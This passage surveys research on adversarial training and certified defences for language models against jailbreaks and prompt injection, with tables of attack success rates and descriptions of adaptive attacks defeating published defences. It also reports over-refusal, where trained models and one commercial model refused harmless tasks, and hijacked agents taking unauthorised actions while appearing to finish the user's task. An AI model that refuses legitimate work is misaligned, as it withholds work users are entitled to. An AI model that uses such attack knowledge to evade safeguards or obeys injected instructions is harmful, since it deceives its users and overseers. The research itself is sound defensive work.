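Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, tested these methods on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests on which each attack succeeded. Circuit Breakers, a related method, redirects the internal states behind harmful replies, and MixAT adds some text attacks to continuous training.

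| Training | GCG | Random variations | Prompts from a diffusion model | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Continuous | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Latent | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit Breakers | 3% | 56% | 92% | 94% |
| MixAT | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

An evaluator who used only the first two attacks would have thought continuous training was almost perfect. Hu and colleagues attribute the failures to two sources of error. PGD may miss the worst change near a training prompt, and the training prompts may not represent the requests that people can write. Earlier methods addressed the first problem, but even an exact search around each training prompt would miss a harmful request phrased entirely differently.

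DAT uses a diffusion language model to generate more varied training prompts, then perturbs each prompt's embeddings. Both parts matter. Without the perturbations, the attack with diffusion prompts succeeded on only 23% of requests, but random variations succeeded on 88%.

They also prove a bound on the error from using generated prompts in place of real ones. If the loss has absolute value at most M, and the two distributions of prompts differ by at most τ on average in total variation distance, the average worst-case losses differ by at most 2Mτ. But nobody can measure τ for natural language, and the bound applies to the true worst-case loss, which PGD only approximates.

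DAT's 32% is probably too favourable, because the test attack generates prompts by the same method as the training. The model also refused more harmless requests. Its score on XSTest, which tests for this, fell from 66% to between 44% and 46% with each of continuous, latent, MixAT and DAT training. General knowledge scores changed little.

### Retesting models trained on known attacks

Developers can also train on attacks made of real text. In red-teaming, people or other models try to elicit unsafe replies from the model, and developers can add the successful prompts to the training data with safe replies. This avoids the gap between embeddings and text, but it covers only the attacks that the red team found and any others to which the model generalises.

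Nasr and colleagues retested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most had originally reported success rates near zero for attackers, and the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Three of the 12 relied on training:

- Meta-SecAlign, a defence against prompt injection, had reported a success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a test for AI agents. The new rate was 96%.
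- StruQ, an earlier defence against prompt injection, failed in every case they tried.
- Circuit Breakers failed on 100% of the harmful requests in a standard benchmark.

The rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues also chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence, which is reasonable for testing whether any attack works. They compare the failures to earlier experience with images, where training on a fixed set of weak attacks gave little protection and only training on attacks optimised inside the training loop led to lasting robustness.

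Chen and colleagues used such a loop to defend against prompt injection. For each training example, another language model proposed 8 injected instructions and revised them over 30 rounds, guided by a judge's scores. The target model then trained on the best of the 240 attempts. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the process took 18 hours on 16 high-end graphics processors and also required queries to commercial models. Perturbing embeddings instead was faster, but they did not find it effective.

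They also changed the training loss. Meta-SecAlign's loss rewards the model for preferring a safe reply but keeps it close to the original model's behaviour on the same injected input, where the original model is easy to hijack. The new loss, SecPO, instead uses the original model's behaviour on the input without the injection as its reference. The table shows how often three attacks that Chen and colleagues had not used in training succeeded against the smaller model.

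| Attack | Meta-SecAlign | With adversarial training | With adversarial training and SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search, 800 attempts | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Tree search, 800 attempts | 84.6% | 31.9% | 12.2% |
| Attacker trained by reinforcement learning, 10 attempts | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |

Fixed attack templates had similar success rates against the first and last of these models, at 1.8% and 1.4%. On AgentDojo, a larger model trained with Meta-SecAlign's method looked much safer than the undefended model under fixed attacks, which succeeded 2.2% of the time compared with 26.9%. Under evolutionary search, the two were almost equally vulnerable, with attack success rates of 78.8% and 81.3%. The rate was 8.8% for Chen and colleagues' version of the larger model.

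That model was trained on a fixed set of attacks that had been optimised against the smaller one. This qualifies the lesson Nasr and colleagues drew, because a fixed set can give substantial protection if its attacks are strong. However, Chen and colleagues did not test whether generating new attacks for the larger model would have worked better.

The 8.8% is 7 successes in 80 cases, so sampling error alone allows a true rate of roughly 4% to 17%. The 8.8% is also only a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. The test attacks all used language models to write prompts, as the training attack did, and the main comparison included no human attackers. The search budget also matters, since *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that adversarial training looked much more effective with a small budget than with a larger one.

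The defence also raised the average cost of a successful attack on AgentDojo from $5.92 to $34.90. Many of the attacks that still succeeded presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's task. On another benchmark, the agent also completed the user's task in 75 of 140 successful attacks, which could make the attack harder to notice.

### Commercial models

Chen and colleagues note that developers keep their production-scale recipes for adversarial training against prompt injection proprietary. Outsiders can test the finished models, but they can't tell how much of the robustness comes from training and how much from filters or other safeguards.

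*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that adaptive attacks on two of Anthropic's models worked far better than fixed methods of disguising a request, which almost never succeeded. Robustness improved from the older model to the newer one, although some of the apparent improvement came from the newer model refusing to engage at all. Robustness then fell in a later point release, so a good result for one version may not hold for the next.

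Refusals also reduce success on harmless tasks. Chen and colleagues found that, without attacks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 70.0% of tasks and GPT-5.5 on 83.3% in AgentDyn, which tests whether agents can adapt their plans to new information. They attribute much of Opus 5's lower score to excessive refusals.

### Certificates for prompts

Rando and colleagues argue that existing defences for language models have no security that anyone can quantify formally. Some certificates do exist, but they cover narrow claims. The simplest, Kumar and colleagues' erase-and-check, protects a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. Against tokens added at the end of a prompt, it works as follows:

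1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, and repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Label the prompt harmful if the filter flags any version.

Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt P, and an attacker adds up to d tokens to its end. One of the shortened versions is then P, so the procedure flags the altered prompt whatever the added tokens are. The certified accuracy is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. Kumar and colleagues report 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a smaller classifier trained for the task.

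A filter that flagged everything would also score 100% on harmful prompts, so accuracy on safe prompts matters too. Each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. If each check had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging a safe prompt, 21 checks would flag 19% of safe prompts. The actual rates for d = 20 were much lower, at 3% for Llama 2 and 2% for the classifier.

The number of checks grows quickly if the attacker may add tokens elsewhere. For a 100-token prompt that may include added tokens, with d = 20, the approximate numbers are:

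| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 2,000 |
| In two blocks anywhere, up to 20 tokens each | 4 million |
| At scattered positions, up to 20 tokens in all | 7 × 10²⁰ |

Kumar and colleagues also offer faster versions that check only some of the erased prompts, but these lose the guarantee. Even the full procedure certifies only the filter's label. It doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter misses in the first place, or requests that have been reworded or translated, because those changes remove tokens as well as add them.

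Randomised smoothing is harder to apply to text because Gaussian noise can't be added to words. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) instead deletes random parts of the user's text and leaves the developer's instructions intact. SmoothLLM, an earlier method, changes random characters in several copies of the prompt and follows the majority of the model's replies. If each changed copy has an 80% chance of defeating the attack, at least three of five copies defeat it 94% of the time.

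The certificate for SmoothLLM, which *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states formally, assumes that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because success rates decline gradually as more characters change. It replaces the assumption with a probability estimated from known attacks. This estimate fits those attacks better, but new attacks may behave differently, so the result isn't a guarantee against every allowed change.

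*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) avoids such assumptions about the attack, but it certifies detectors of harmful prompts instead of the model's full replies, and it calls its own bound weak. It draws a million noisy samples to certify each prompt, which would take almost three hours at 10 milliseconds per sample.
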